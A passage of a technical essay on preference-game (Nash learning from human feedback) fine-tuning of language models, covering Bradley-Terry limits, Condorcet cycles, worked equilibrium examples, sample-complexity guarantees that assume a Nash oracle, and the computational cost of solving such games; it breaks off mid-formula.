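# The cost of Nash-equilibrium oracles in online preference-based fine-tuning, and what can replace them

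## What is a preference game, and what does its Nash equilibrium offer?

In preference-based fine-tuning, a language model learns from comparisons. A person, or a second model acting as judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model to make responses like the winner more likely. Most developers first convert the comparisons into a numerical score for each response and train the model to score highly. A smaller line of research skips the score and treats training as a game between two players. Each player submits a policy, which is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The player then receives the probability that the judge prefers its response to the opponent's. Training aims for the game's Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

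The strongest guarantees for learning such a policy from fresh comparisons assume a Nash oracle, a subroutine that returns the exact equilibrium of any preference game. Nobody knows how to build one for the space of all possible texts, so much recent work on preference games aims to develop algorithms that don't need one.

### The reward score and its limits

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. The developer trains the model on example answers, fits a reward model to human comparisons, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the model's responses. The reward model usually takes the Bradley-Terry form. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the chance that a labeller prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between the scores:

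P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This formula follows if a labeller perceives each response's score plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the response whose noisy score is higher.

Giving each response a single score makes preferences transitive. If most labellers prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, most must prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry formula is stricter, because it requires the odds of preferring A to C to equal the product of the other two odds. If labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and B to C with probability 0.7 (7 to 3), they must prefer A to C with probability of about 0.95 (21 to 1).

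Groups of people need not behave like that. Suppose a third of the labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no pair is exactly tied, a reward function can reproduce the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The reward function only has to give the majority's favourite in each pair the higher number, so replacing Bradley-Terry with a more flexible formula doesn't help when there is a cycle, as long as each response still gets one number.

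A preference model avoids the restriction by taking both responses as input and returning the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. The only constraint is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) add up to one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest starting from a language model prompted to choose between two answers and refining it on human labels. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes another design, which allows for cyclic preferences. The model maps each response to a vector and compares two vectors with an operation that changes sign when the responses are swapped.

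### The game and its equilibrium

We can extend preferences from responses to policies by defining P(π1 ≻ π2) as the probability that a response drawn from π1 beats one drawn from π2, averaged over prompts. In the preference game, one player picks π1 and receives P(π1 ≻ π2), while the other picks π2 and receives 1 − P(π1 ≻ π2). The payoffs always sum to one, and the rules are the same for both players.

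Developers usually also want the trained policy to stay near a reference policy π_ref, the model as it was before preference training. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give one reason: a learned preference model is accurate only near the kind of text that its training data contained. The regularised game charges each player for departing from π_ref:

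J(π1, π2) = P(π1 ≻ π2) − β KL(π1‖π_ref) + β KL(π2‖π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and the coefficient β sets how heavily the KL penalty is weighted. Munos and colleagues write τ for β, and Ye and colleagues write 1/η. Player one maximises J and player two minimises it, so player two's penalty has a plus sign.

Swapping the players turns J into 1 − J. When both play the same policy, the penalties cancel and J is one half. Neither player can guarantee more than one half, because the other could then do the same and their payoffs must sum to one. The value of the game is therefore one half.

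Without the penalty, the game may have several equilibria. If all responses tie with each other, for example, every policy is an equilibrium. When β is above zero, there is only one. Munos and colleagues prove this by taking two supposed equilibria and combining their optimality conditions. The preference terms cancel, leaving β times the KL divergences between the two, which must therefore be zero. Swapping the players' policies in an equilibrium also gives an equilibrium, and since there is only one, both players must use the same policy, called the Nash policy, π*.

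It has an explicit form, though a circular one. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, state it for the logarithms of the probabilities. In terms of the probabilities themselves it reads

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(P(y ≻ π* | x)/β)

Reward maximisation with a KL penalty has a solution of the same form, with a fixed reward r(x, y) in the exponent. In the preference game, the reward is replaced by the response's win rate against π*, which changes whenever the policy changes. Solving for π* therefore means finding a policy that the formula returns when that same policy is the opponent.

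The usual yardstick for an imperfect policy is the duality gap, which adds up what a best-responding opponent could gain against each player:

gap(π1, π2) = max_π J(π, π2) − min_π J(π1, π)

If both players use the same policy π̂, the duality gap is twice the amount by which π̂'s payoff against its strongest opponent falls below one half. Ye and colleagues use this to convert a guarantee of ε for one player into a duality gap of at most 2ε. The gap is zero if and only if π̂ is the Nash policy.

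As β approaches zero, the Nash policy comes to win at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. But this guarantee only covers the average. Horwitz and colleagues object that two policies with the same win rate can differ greatly in how bad their worst responses are, and that a response some people love and others hate can score the same on average as one everybody finds acceptable.

### Two cycles worked through

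With three responses and no penalty, preferences can form a symmetric cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. A policy that always gives the same response loses every time to an opponent that gives the response that beats it. Whichever response the opponent chooses, the uniform policy wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time, and gives the same response as the opponent in the remaining third, which is a tie worth one half.

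Only the uniform policy guarantees a win probability of at least one half against every opponent. Let a, b and c be the weights a policy puts on A, B and C. An opponent who plays A wins with probability a/2 + b, which is at most one half only if b ≤ c. The same calculation gives c ≤ a for B and a ≤ b for C. Together, b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, so the three weights must be equal.

Now make the cycle lopsided, with P(A ≻ B) = 0.9, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. The equilibrium puts 2/7 on A, 1/7 on B and 4/7 on C. Each response's win rate against this mixture is:

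- A: (2/7)(0.5) + (1/7)(0.9) + (4/7)(0.4) = 3.5/7 = 0.5
- B: (2/7)(0.1) + (1/7)(0.5) + (4/7)(0.7) = 3.5/7 = 0.5
- C: (2/7)(0.6) + (1/7)(0.3) + (4/7)(0.5) = 3.5/7 = 0.5

Every response ties with the equilibrium policy, so every mixture of responses does too, and the policy's duality gap is 0. The gap is 0.2 for the policy that always answers A, 0.8 for always B, 0.4 for always C, and 0.2 for the uniform policy. Each response's equilibrium weight is proportional to the margin above one half in the comparison between the other two. C gets the most weight because A's win over B is the most decisive of the three, and C is the response that beats A.

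Munos and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry reward model that best fits the same preferences gives every response its correct average win rate against the distribution of responses in the training data. If the data contain A, B and C equally often, those rates are 0.60, 0.43 and 0.47, so A gets the highest score. A policy trained to maximise the score answers A, and an opponent who always answers C beats it 60% of the time. If 80% of the sampled responses are C and the rest divide equally between A and B, the win rates become 0.46, 0.62 and 0.49. B then gets the highest score, although it loses to A 90% of the time. If the data come from the Nash policy, all the win rates are one half and the fitted reward is the same for every response. The fitted reward differs across these three cases only because the sampling does. A perfect preference model does not depend on the sampling, although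 Munos and colleagues concede that one learned from limited data will still be better where the data are dense.

The KL penalty shifts the equilibrium as well. With a uniform reference policy, the symmetric cycle keeps its uniform equilibrium at every β. For the lopsided cycle, solving the fixed-point formula numerically gives the following:

| β | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Best opponent's win rate, penalties ignored |
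|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.308 | 0.326 | 59.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.434 | 0.148 | 0.418 | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.306 | 0.134 | 0.560 | 50.4% |
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 50.0% |

The last column shows that a regularised Nash policy is unbeaten only when the penalties are counted. At β = 1 the policy barely moves from the reference, and an opponent who always answers A clearly beats it on preferences alone.

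### From dueling bandits to language models

The idea predates its use on language models. In 2009 Yisong Yue and colleagues posed the dueling-bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees only which one wins. Most of the early work assumed a Condorcet winner, a single action that beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped that assumption, let the best action depend on observable context, and proposed a target they named the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. They preferred it to two older substitutes, the action with the most pairwise wins and the action with the best record against a random opponent, because adding duplicate actions can change both of those but not the von Neumann winner's guarantee.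 This matters for language models, which often produce near-duplicates. The von Neumann winners also needed little randomisation in tests. In more than a million preference matrices built from search-ranking functions and simulated clicks, none mixed more than five rankers, and most used one or three. Munos and colleagues later applied the same solution to language models as Nash learning from human feedback, with the KL penalty added, and tried it on text summarisation.

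### Learning from one label at a time

In the online version of the problem, the learner starts without knowing the preference model P. In each round, it receives a prompt x and chooses two responses, y and y′, typically by sampling from two policies it maintains. A labeller compares them and returns one binary label, which favours y with probability P(y ≻ y′ | x). The label is noisy, so the weaker response sometimes wins. The learner updates its estimate of P and its policies before the next prompt.

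Unlike an offline learner, whose comparisons are fixed in advance, an online learner can choose which responses to compare. A fixed dataset is useful only if it covers the responses that matter, and Ye and colleagues doubt that it can. They considered using one model, Gemma-7B-it, to collect data for training a smaller one, Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two over 15,000 prompts. With a divergence that large, the data would contain very few of the responses the smaller model tends to write. An online learner can request comparisons of responses its own policy is likely to produce, or of those for which its estimate is most uncertain.

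Success here requires solving a statistical problem and a computational one. The statistical problem is to collect enough labels, on the right pairs, to learn the preferences P that define the game. The computational problem is to find the equilibrium once P is known. Both are easy in the lopsided cycle, which has only three unknown numbers and an equilibrium that takes a line of algebra to find, but they are hard in a language model. Progress on one problem does not necessarily bring progress on the other.

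Dudík and colleagues give a bound with separate terms for estimation error and solver error. If the estimated game is within ε′ of the true game for every pair of policies, and the solver comes within ε of the estimated game's equilibrium, then the resulting policy falls short of the true equilibrium by at most 2ε′ + ε. Suppose the learner in the lopsided cycle knows two of the probabilities exactly but has seen only 100 comparisons of C with A. The standard error is about 0.05, so an unlucky learner might estimate 0.48 when the truth is 0.6. In the estimated game A beats both rivals, so even a perfect solver (ε = 0) returns "always A", whereas the true equilibrium is (2/7, 1/7, 4/7). Yet the shortfall of "always A" in the true game is only 0.1, well below the bound of 0.24. Estimation errors can therefore move the equilibrium a long way while reducing the win rate only slightly.

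Assuming a Nash oracle means assuming that ε is zero, so only the statistical problem remains. The usual candidate for solving the computational problem is mirror descent, an iterative method that improves a policy in small steps.

### Could a reward model do the job anyway?

There is a serious case for keeping the reward model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list practical benefits: developers can train it with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own before any policy depends on it, and use it to score any amount of unlabelled text. The game also seems to add little if preferences contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a penalty, any Condorcet winner is the only equilibrium, and a reward function that ranks every pair correctly puts the same response first. Even a cycle may not matter.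 In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them by one to three points, so the equilibrium is that fourth response alone.

When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured cycles directly in three AI judges comparing triples of long answers, and found them in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of cases. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that, across 20 models choosing between options drawn from Quora, cycles become rarer as capability rises (a correlation of −0.67). Some of that trend may come from position bias, the tendency to favour whichever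 option comes first. Without the strongly biased models, the correlation on Quora weakens to −0.60, and on GDPval, the other task set, it falls to a statistically insignificant −0.25. Neither paper establishes how often human preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* reports cycle rates only for the AI judges, not for the 1.3 million human labels in its dataset.

Bradley-Terry can be wrong even when preferences are transitive, which is a better argument for the preference game than the claim that cycles are common. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits paired comparisons into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Cycles appear only when the cyclic part dominates. When it is present but smaller, majority preferences are transitive but Bradley-Terry is still wrong, and it can even rank the wrong response first. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability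 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.99. There is no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner. But on evenly sampled data, B has the best average record because it beats C so often (0.63 against 0.57 for A, counting each response's 0.5 against itself). A fitted Bradley-Terry model therefore scores B highest, even though B loses to A 60% of the time.

Munos and colleagues show that even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, the policy with the highest expected reward can lose to another permitted policy. In their example, policies must give one response exactly twice the probability of another, and the highest-reward policy loses by 50 to 49. A strong KL penalty can have a similar effect.

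A reward model is also less likely to fit the preferences as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more labellers, each drawing a ranking at random from a broad family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast in the number of responses. That cycle may lie among responses that no sensible policy would give, so their companion result is more relevant. It shows that the probability that any Condorcet winner exists goes to zero, though slowly, at a rate of roughly 1/√n for three labellers and n responses. Both results assume that no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest, which is implausible for a factual question with one right answer but quite reasonable for a request for advice or a poem.

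Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same starting checkpoint on the same data, and tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark for predicting which of two responses is better. On reasoning problems, the preference model's accuracy was 80.7% against the reward model's 74.2% when both were built on Gemma-2B, and 94.8% against 87.8% when both were built on LLaMA3-8B. Differences in the other categories were under two points. These results are a good argument for comparing responses side by side, but weak evidence about cycles, because reading two solutions together may simply make an error easier to spot.

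So the reward model is probably adequate where one consistent judge supplies the labels and the scores fit well, and hardest to defend where the labels come from people who want different things. In either case, dropping it means training loses a fixed target. With a reward model, any method that raises the score makes progress. In the preference game, the target moves with the policy, and a step that beats the current policy can take it further from the equilibrium. In the symmetric cycle, for example, a player who keeps switching to whatever beats the current choice goes from A to C to B and back to A.

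## Which learning guarantees assume a Nash oracle?

The strongest guarantees for learning a preference game from fresh labels set the moving target aside by assuming a Nash oracle, which Ye and colleagues define formally. Given any preference function P from the class under consideration, and a reference policy π_ref, the learner can compute

π_P = argmax over π1 of min over π2 of J_P(π1, π2)

Here J_P is the regularised payoff J with P as the preference model. The maximum and minimum range over every policy that can produce the same responses as π_ref. The definition therefore does not limit the number of possible texts or require that a neural network of any given size be able to represent the solution.

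### One policy to win and one to explore

Ye and colleagues' online algorithm works in batches, because updating a language model after every label would be too expensive. The learner starts with a class of candidate preference functions, which Ye and colleagues assume to be finite and to contain the true one. In each of T rounds, the learner

1. fits a preference function P̂ to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate that makes those labels most probable;
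2. calls the Nash oracle on P̂ to get the main policy;
3. chooses a second policy, the "enhancer", as the opponent against which P̂ is least certain how the main policy would do;
4. draws m prompts, samples one response from each policy, and collects a label for each pair.

At the end, the learner keeps whichever main policy does best on a validation set.

To measure uncertainty about an opponent π2, the learner looks for the candidate P that maximises this ratio:

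|P(π̂ ≻ π2) − P̂(π̂ ≻ π2)| / √(λ + squared disagreement between P and P̂ on past data)

Here π̂ is the main policy and λ is a small constant. A large ratio means that two candidates agree about the comparisons already made but disagree about this one. The eluder coefficient is the largest total that the squared ratio can reach over T rounds, with each round contributing at most 1. It measures how long new comparisons can remain hard to predict from the earlier data, for a given class of functions.

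The theorem sets T to the smallest number of rounds that is at least twice the eluder coefficient, and the batch size to

m = 18 T log(2T|𝒫|/δ) / ε²

where |𝒫| is the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the T main policies then has a payoff within ε of one half against its strongest opponent.

When T is at least twice the eluder coefficient, the squared ratio averages at most one half, so it is at most one half in some round. The enhancer is the opponent with the largest ratio, so in that round P̂ estimates the main policy's win rate against any opponent to within order ε. The proof then uses the oracle, which makes the main policy an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. The policy's win rate in that game is therefore at least one half against any opponent, and its win rate in the true game is lower by at most order ε.

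If the eluder coefficient is 10, there are a million candidates, and δ and ε are both 0.05, the learner needs 20 rounds of about 3 million labels each. The total of 59 million is about 45 times the number of human labels in *LFQA-HP-1M*, but the learner calls the oracle only 20 times. Halving ε would quadruple the number of labels, but would change the number of calls only through the eluder coefficient, which depends weakly on ε in simple classes such as linear functions. The theorem is a worst-case result with loose constants, but it shows that the label count grows much faster than the number of equilibria to compute.

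Ye and colleagues acknowledge that "the computational challenge is hidden in Definition 2", which defines the oracle. They contrast their work with that of Munos and colleagues, who assume a known preference model and study how to compute its equilibrium, and they consider the two lines of work complementary. When they train language models, they use an approximate solver. Choosing the enhancer is a second hard computation because it also requires a search over all policies. They say this search "can be challenging" and replace it with a heuristic in practice.

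### Learning without deliberate exploration

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the enhancer is unnecessary. The learner draws one response from its current policy and the other from π_ref, without seeking out uncertain comparisons. After each label, it refits the preference function and moves to the exact Nash policy of the new estimate.

Greedy methods usually fail in problems of this kind because a learner may never retry an option that looked bad early on. The KL penalty prevents this. In the fixed-point formula for a Nash policy, the win rate in the exponent lies between zero and one, so the policy's probability for any response is within a factor of e^(1/β) of π_ref's. This means π_ref sometimes produces the responses the equilibrium favours, so sampling from it eventually yields the comparisons the learner needs.

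The penalty also reduces the shortfall caused by estimation errors. After t labels, the estimation error is typically of order 1/√t. The total shortfall over T rounds, known as the regret, grows like √T if each round's shortfall is proportional to this error, but only like log T if it is proportional to the squared error. Over a million rounds, the sum of 1/√t is about 2,000 and the sum of 1/t is about 14. Without a penalty, √T growth can be unavoidable, because a small error can move the equilibrium a long way, as it did in the lopsided cycle. With a penalty, the equilibrium shifts smoothly as the estimate changes, and a small shift away from an optimum causes a shortfall roughly proportional to the square of the shift.

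Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of greedy sampling is at most of order

exp(1/β) · (eluder dimension) · log(|𝒫|T/δ)

where the eluder dimension is a close relative of the eluder coefficient. They describe this as logarithmic in T, but the eluder dimension can itself grow logarithmically, which makes the rate (log T)². By their reckoning, the earlier algorithm's guarantee corresponds to regret of order √T. In terms of labels, reaching a shortfall of ε takes a number proportional to 1/ε (up to logarithms) instead of 1/ε².

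The exponential factor appears because the proof repeatedly replaces an average over some policy's responses with an average over π_ref's, and each replacement can introduce a factor of e^(1/β). Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, put the combined factor at e^(9/β), which is about 8,100 at β = 1 and about 10³⁹ at β = 0.1. If the two bounds were otherwise equal, greedy sampling would be guaranteed to need fewer labels than Ye and colleagues' algorithm only for ε below e^(−9/β), or roughly 0.0001 at β = 1.

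Developers also can't avoid the problem by keeping β large. Ye and colleagues cite earlier reward-based training in which the trained model was, on average, more than e²⁵ times as likely to produce its responses as the starting model was. A Nash policy could move that far only if β were 0.04 or less, and at β = 0.04 a single factor of e^(1/β) is about 70 billion.

The exponential factor may be an artefact of the proof, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. In their simulations, which had six possible responses, greedy sampling accumulated regret at about the same rate as methods that explore deliberately and finished with only slightly more. But they ran these tests at β = 1, where the factor is relatively mild, so the results provide little evidence about weaker penalties.

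Greedy sampling is easier to run than Ye and colleagues' earlier algorithm because it avoids the enhancer. Wu and colleagues found the enhancer "computationally heavy and difficult to implement" even with six responses, and compared against a tournament-based substitute instead. But greedy sampling is also harder to run because it needs a new exact equilibrium after every label, while Ye and colleagues' algorithm needed one per batch. Wu and colleagues do not list this among their method's limitations.

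### A bilinear model of preferences

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by assuming more about the preferences and the data. Their generalised bilinear preference model has the form

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = μ(φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y′))

Here φ(x, y) is a known vector of d features describing the response, with length at most one. Θ is an unknown d × d matrix, and μ is an increasing function that turns any number into a probability, such as the logistic function σ from the Bradley-Terry model. The matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the two responses therefore flips the sign of the number inside μ, and the two probabilities add up to one. The rank of Θ is at most 2r, so only a limited number of directions in feature space affect preferences. (Skew-symmetric matrices always have even rank.)

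Even r = 1 allows cycles. The model fits the lopsided cycle exactly if A, B and C each have their own coordinate and Θ contains the log-odds of the three comparisons: 2.20 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. With r = 1 it can also represent a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are linear in the features, as long as one feature has the same value for every response. The real restriction is that the features are fixed in advance, so the learner estimates how they interact but never learns new ones.

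Lee and colleagues give the learner three oracles:

- one that samples a response from a given policy;
- one that fits Θ to the labels by regularised maximum likelihood;
- one that returns the Nash policy for a given Θ.

Language models already generate samples, and standard methods can solve the fitting problem because it is convex. Only the third operation is difficult.

Their main result bounds the shortfall of the estimated game's equilibrium by a constant times the squared error in Θ. Let π̂ be the policy the oracle returns for the estimate Θ̂, and let π̃ be its strongest opponent in the true game. Let X be how far π̂ falls short of one half against π̃, which is half its duality gap. Let e be the root-mean-square length of (Θ − Θ̂)φ over π̂'s responses, and let L bound the first and second derivatives of μ (L = 1/4 works for the logistic function). With a KL penalty, the argument goes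 as follows.

1. Since π̂ is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, it earns at least one half against π̃ there. X is therefore at most the difference between π̂'s estimated and true win rates against π̃. The penalties are the same in both games and cancel.
2. To first order, that difference is linear in the error Θ − Θ̂. If the opponent were π̂ itself, skew-symmetry would make the linear part average to zero. Only the distance D between π̂ and π̃ matters, and the linear part is at most L·D·e. The remaining part is at most L·e²/2.
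3. The penalty makes it costly for the opponent to move far from π̂. Moving from π̂ to π̃ gains the opponent X, and because the KL penalty is strongly convex (it curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic), X must be at least βD²/2. So D is at most √(2X/β).
4. Combining these gives X ≤ L·e·√(2X/β) + L·e²/2. X appears on both sides, and solving for it gives X ≤ 2L²e²/β + L·e².

With the logistic function and β = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.015 when the error e is 0.1, and at most 0.00015 when e is 0.01. The bound now depends on the penalty through 1/β instead of an exponential. The proof does not use the explicit formula for a KL-regularised policy, so it holds for any strongly convex penalty, which was Lee and colleagues' main aim.

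A bound on the shortfall is useful only if the error in Θ shrinks, which requires varied data. Lee and colleagues assume access to an exploration policy ρ whose responses vary in every direction of feature space, meaning that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under ρ is at least some C_min > 0. Because the feature vectors have length at most one, C_min cannot exceed 1/d. This condition is much weaker than covering every plausible response, since a modest number of varied responses can span the feature space. They suggest sampling from several models or at several temperatures, but acknowledge that the condition may still be too restrictive for preference training in general.

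They analyse two algorithms under this condition. The first is a version of greedy sampling in which the second response comes from ρ. With the logistic function, and leaving out constants and a factor for how flat that function can get, its regret is at most the smaller of

d⁴ (log(T/d))² / (β C_min) and d² √T log(T/d) / √C_min

The second expression does not involve β, so the guarantee still holds as the penalty vanishes, whereas the e^(9/β) bound becomes infinite. In simulations with 20 and 40 possible responses, Lee and colleagues found that regret grew like log T under a strong penalty and like √T under a very weak one, as predicted.

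The powers of d matter at any realistic scale, though. With d = 10, C_min = 0.1 (the best possible value) and β = 0.1, the two expressions come to about 130 million and 3.6 million after a million rounds. Both exceed the largest possible regret, which is one million because each round adds at most one. The theorem describes how regret eventually grows, but it doesn't help a developer decide how many labels to buy.

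The other algorithm, explore-then-commit, calls the oracle only once. The learner draws both responses from ρ for T₀ rounds, fits Θ with a penalty that favours low rank, computes one equilibrium, and uses it for the remaining rounds. Exploration costs at most one per round, and each later round costs about 1/T₀ if the shortfall is proportional to the squared error. The total, T₀ + T/T₀, is smallest when T₀ is about √T. If the shortfall were proportional to the error itself, the best choice would be T^(2/3). The full bounds reflect both cases:

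√(r T log(d/δ) / β) / C_min² and (r T² log(d/δ) / C_min⁴)^(1/3)

These bounds depend on the rank r, whereas the greedy bound depends on d⁴. But 1/C_min is at least d, so the coverage condition still depends on the number of features, and T must be large before the result applies.

| Algorithm | Source of the second response | Oracle calls | Guarantee | Largest factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
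| Main policy with enhancer | Most uncertain opponent | One per batch | Shortfall ε after about 1/ε² labels | Square of the eluder coefficient |
| Greedy sampling with π_ref | Reference policy | One per label | Regret of order (log T)² | e^(9/β) |
| Greedy sampling with ρ | Exploration policy | One per label | Regret of order (log T)²/β or √T | d⁴/C_min or d²/√C_min |
| Explore-then-commit | Exploration policy | One in total | Regret of order √(T/β) or T^(2/3) | 1/C_min² or 1/C_min^(4/3) |

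### What "tractable" concedes

Lee and colleagues describe their learner as "tractable (not necessarily efficient)", meaning that it handles responses and matrices only through the three oracles. The analysis counts labels but doesn't limit how long an oracle takes to answer. The theorems would therefore hold even if the Nash oracle worked by listing every possible 500-token text.

Lee and colleagues hold estimation to a stricter standard of tractability than the equilibrium step, which they leave to an oracle. In a footnote, they call Wu and colleagues' algorithm intractable under the bilinear model because it would have to fit Θ while enforcing the rank limit exactly. They avoid that difficulty by using a convex fitting problem. Both earlier papers rely on the same oracle, as does 2025 work on learning regularised games by Nayak and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues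 also cite.

An earlier paper, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023), shows that assuming a Nash oracle is not always necessary. It considers agents that take a sequence of actions, with a judge comparing the resulting trajectories. The goal is to find a von Neumann winner, with no KL penalty, which amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player Markov game, a multi-step game in which actions change the state. When the judge's preference depends only on the final state, each player can independently run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that change. This is computationally efficient when there are few states or when the problem has a suitable linear structure.

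Language models technically fit the easy case, in which the judge's preference depends only on the final state. If a model writes one token at a time and the state is the text so far, the final state is the whole response. But then there are as many final states as possible responses, so an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of states doesn't help.

### Why assume an oracle at all?

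Separating the two problems is useful because human labels are expensive, and a faster solver does not make them cheaper. Setting computation aside shows how many labels the learning problem itself requires. If that number had to grow exponentially with the length of a response, the approach would be impractical even with better solvers. The results above show that it need not, at least when the class of preference functions is simple enough.

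The separation also lets anyone who builds a solver with known accuracy reuse most of the analysis. In Ye and colleagues' proof, the solver's error adds to the final shortfall once. If we follow the same error through Lee and colleagues' argument, it adds at most twice its size. Wu and colleagues' proof is harder to reuse because it requires the policy's probability for every response to be within a factor of e^(1/β) of π_ref's. An exact Nash policy always meets this condition, but a neural network trained to approximate one may not.

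Many of the subroutines that learning theory assumes are intractable in the worst case. A common one is the regression oracle, which finds the function in a given class that best fits a dataset. This assumption is easier to accept because developers routinely fit large neural networks to data, usually with good results. The Nash oracle has no comparable record for games over all possible texts. There may also be no efficient algorithm that achieves the label counts possible when the oracle's computation is ignored. In that case, counting labels separately from computation would make the problem look easier than it is.

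Lee and colleagues call efficient versions of their algorithms "a practical priority" and suggest three places to start: online mirror descent for the estimation step, its optimistic form for solving the game, and reductions to regression oracles.

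## What would one call to the oracle cost?

A Nash equilibrium is much easier to compute in a preference game than in a general game, because the payoffs in a preference game always sum to one. Nash equilibria have a reputation for being hard to compute because of results about general-sum games, in which both players can gain or lose together. In the mid-2000s Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium of a general game is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games.

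### An easy problem with too many actions

A two-player game with constant-sum payoffs is a linear program, as John von Neumann first observed. For one prompt with N possible responses, the program chooses weights π(y₁), …, π(y_N) that are non-negative and add up to one, and it

maximises v subject to Σ_j π(y_j) P(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every response y_i

The constraints require the policy to win with probability at least v against each response, and the optimal v is one half. Standard solvers take time polynomial in N. With the KL penalty, the problem is no longer linear, but it is still convex and can be solved in polynomial time.

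A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens. With N this large, no computer can store one weight for each text, let alone the 10^1000 entries of the preference matrix.

The number of rounds an iterative solver needs is much less of a problem. Multiplicative weights, a method that raises the weight of each action according to how well that action has done, needs rounds in proportion to log N divided by the square of the accuracy. When N is 10^500, its natural logarithm is only about 1,151. But every round updates all N weights, so the total time still grows in proportion to N.

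### What a perfect best response would buy

Language-model developers can search this space without listing it. If the opponent's policy is fixed, a response's win rate against it is an ordinary reward, and reinforcement learning can train a model to raise it. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) asked how much a perfect, instant version of this search, called a best-response oracle, would speed up solving a game. In one step, their solver can either look up any single payoff or submit any mixture of the opponent's actions and receive the best reply to it.

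Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that uses the oracle to reach an ε-approximate equilibrium in time of order √N/ε², ignoring logarithms. This is a quadratic improvement in N over solvers without the oracle, which need time of order N. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than √N in the worst case, even if it only has to get within 1/4 of the game's value. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) proves nearly the same bound for games in which every payoff is +1 or −1, so the difficulty does not come from finely graded payoffs. Its hard games are built around a hidden function. Anyone who can evaluate that function can find a best reply with about log N evaluations for each action in the opponent's mixture, so the powerful oracle provides little more information than a local search would.

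The lower bound has to be adjusted for preference games because it concerns how hard it is to find a game's value, which in a preference game is always one half. Any zero-sum game can be made symmetric by having each player name both a row and a column, then flipping a fair coin to decide who plays the rows. A good policy for the symmetric version contains good strategies for both sides of the original game, from which the original value can be calculated. Since the symmetric version has N² actions, the lower bound grows with the fourth root of the number of actions instead of the square root. For a preference game with 10^500 responses and no penalty, the worst case therefore takes at least about 10^125 steps, and Hazan and Koren's algorithm would take about 10^250.

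Hazan and Koren contrast this with statistical learning, where a learner that can always find the best-fitting of N hypotheses needs a number of examples proportional to log N. The same kind of oracle therefore makes estimation fast but leaves equilibrium computation slow. This is a good reason to treat a regression oracle as a much milder assumption than a Nash oracle.

### Preferences that would be easier

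These are worst-case results, and real preferences have structure. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no penalty, the response with the highest score is the best reply to every opponent, so a single best-response call solves the game.

Cyclic preferences can be manageable too. In the bilinear model that Lee and colleagues study, suppose the function μ is linear, μ(z) = ½ + z, which their assumptions allow. Averaging over responses then gives

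P(π1 ≻ π2) = ½ + φ̄₁ᵀ Θ φ̄₂

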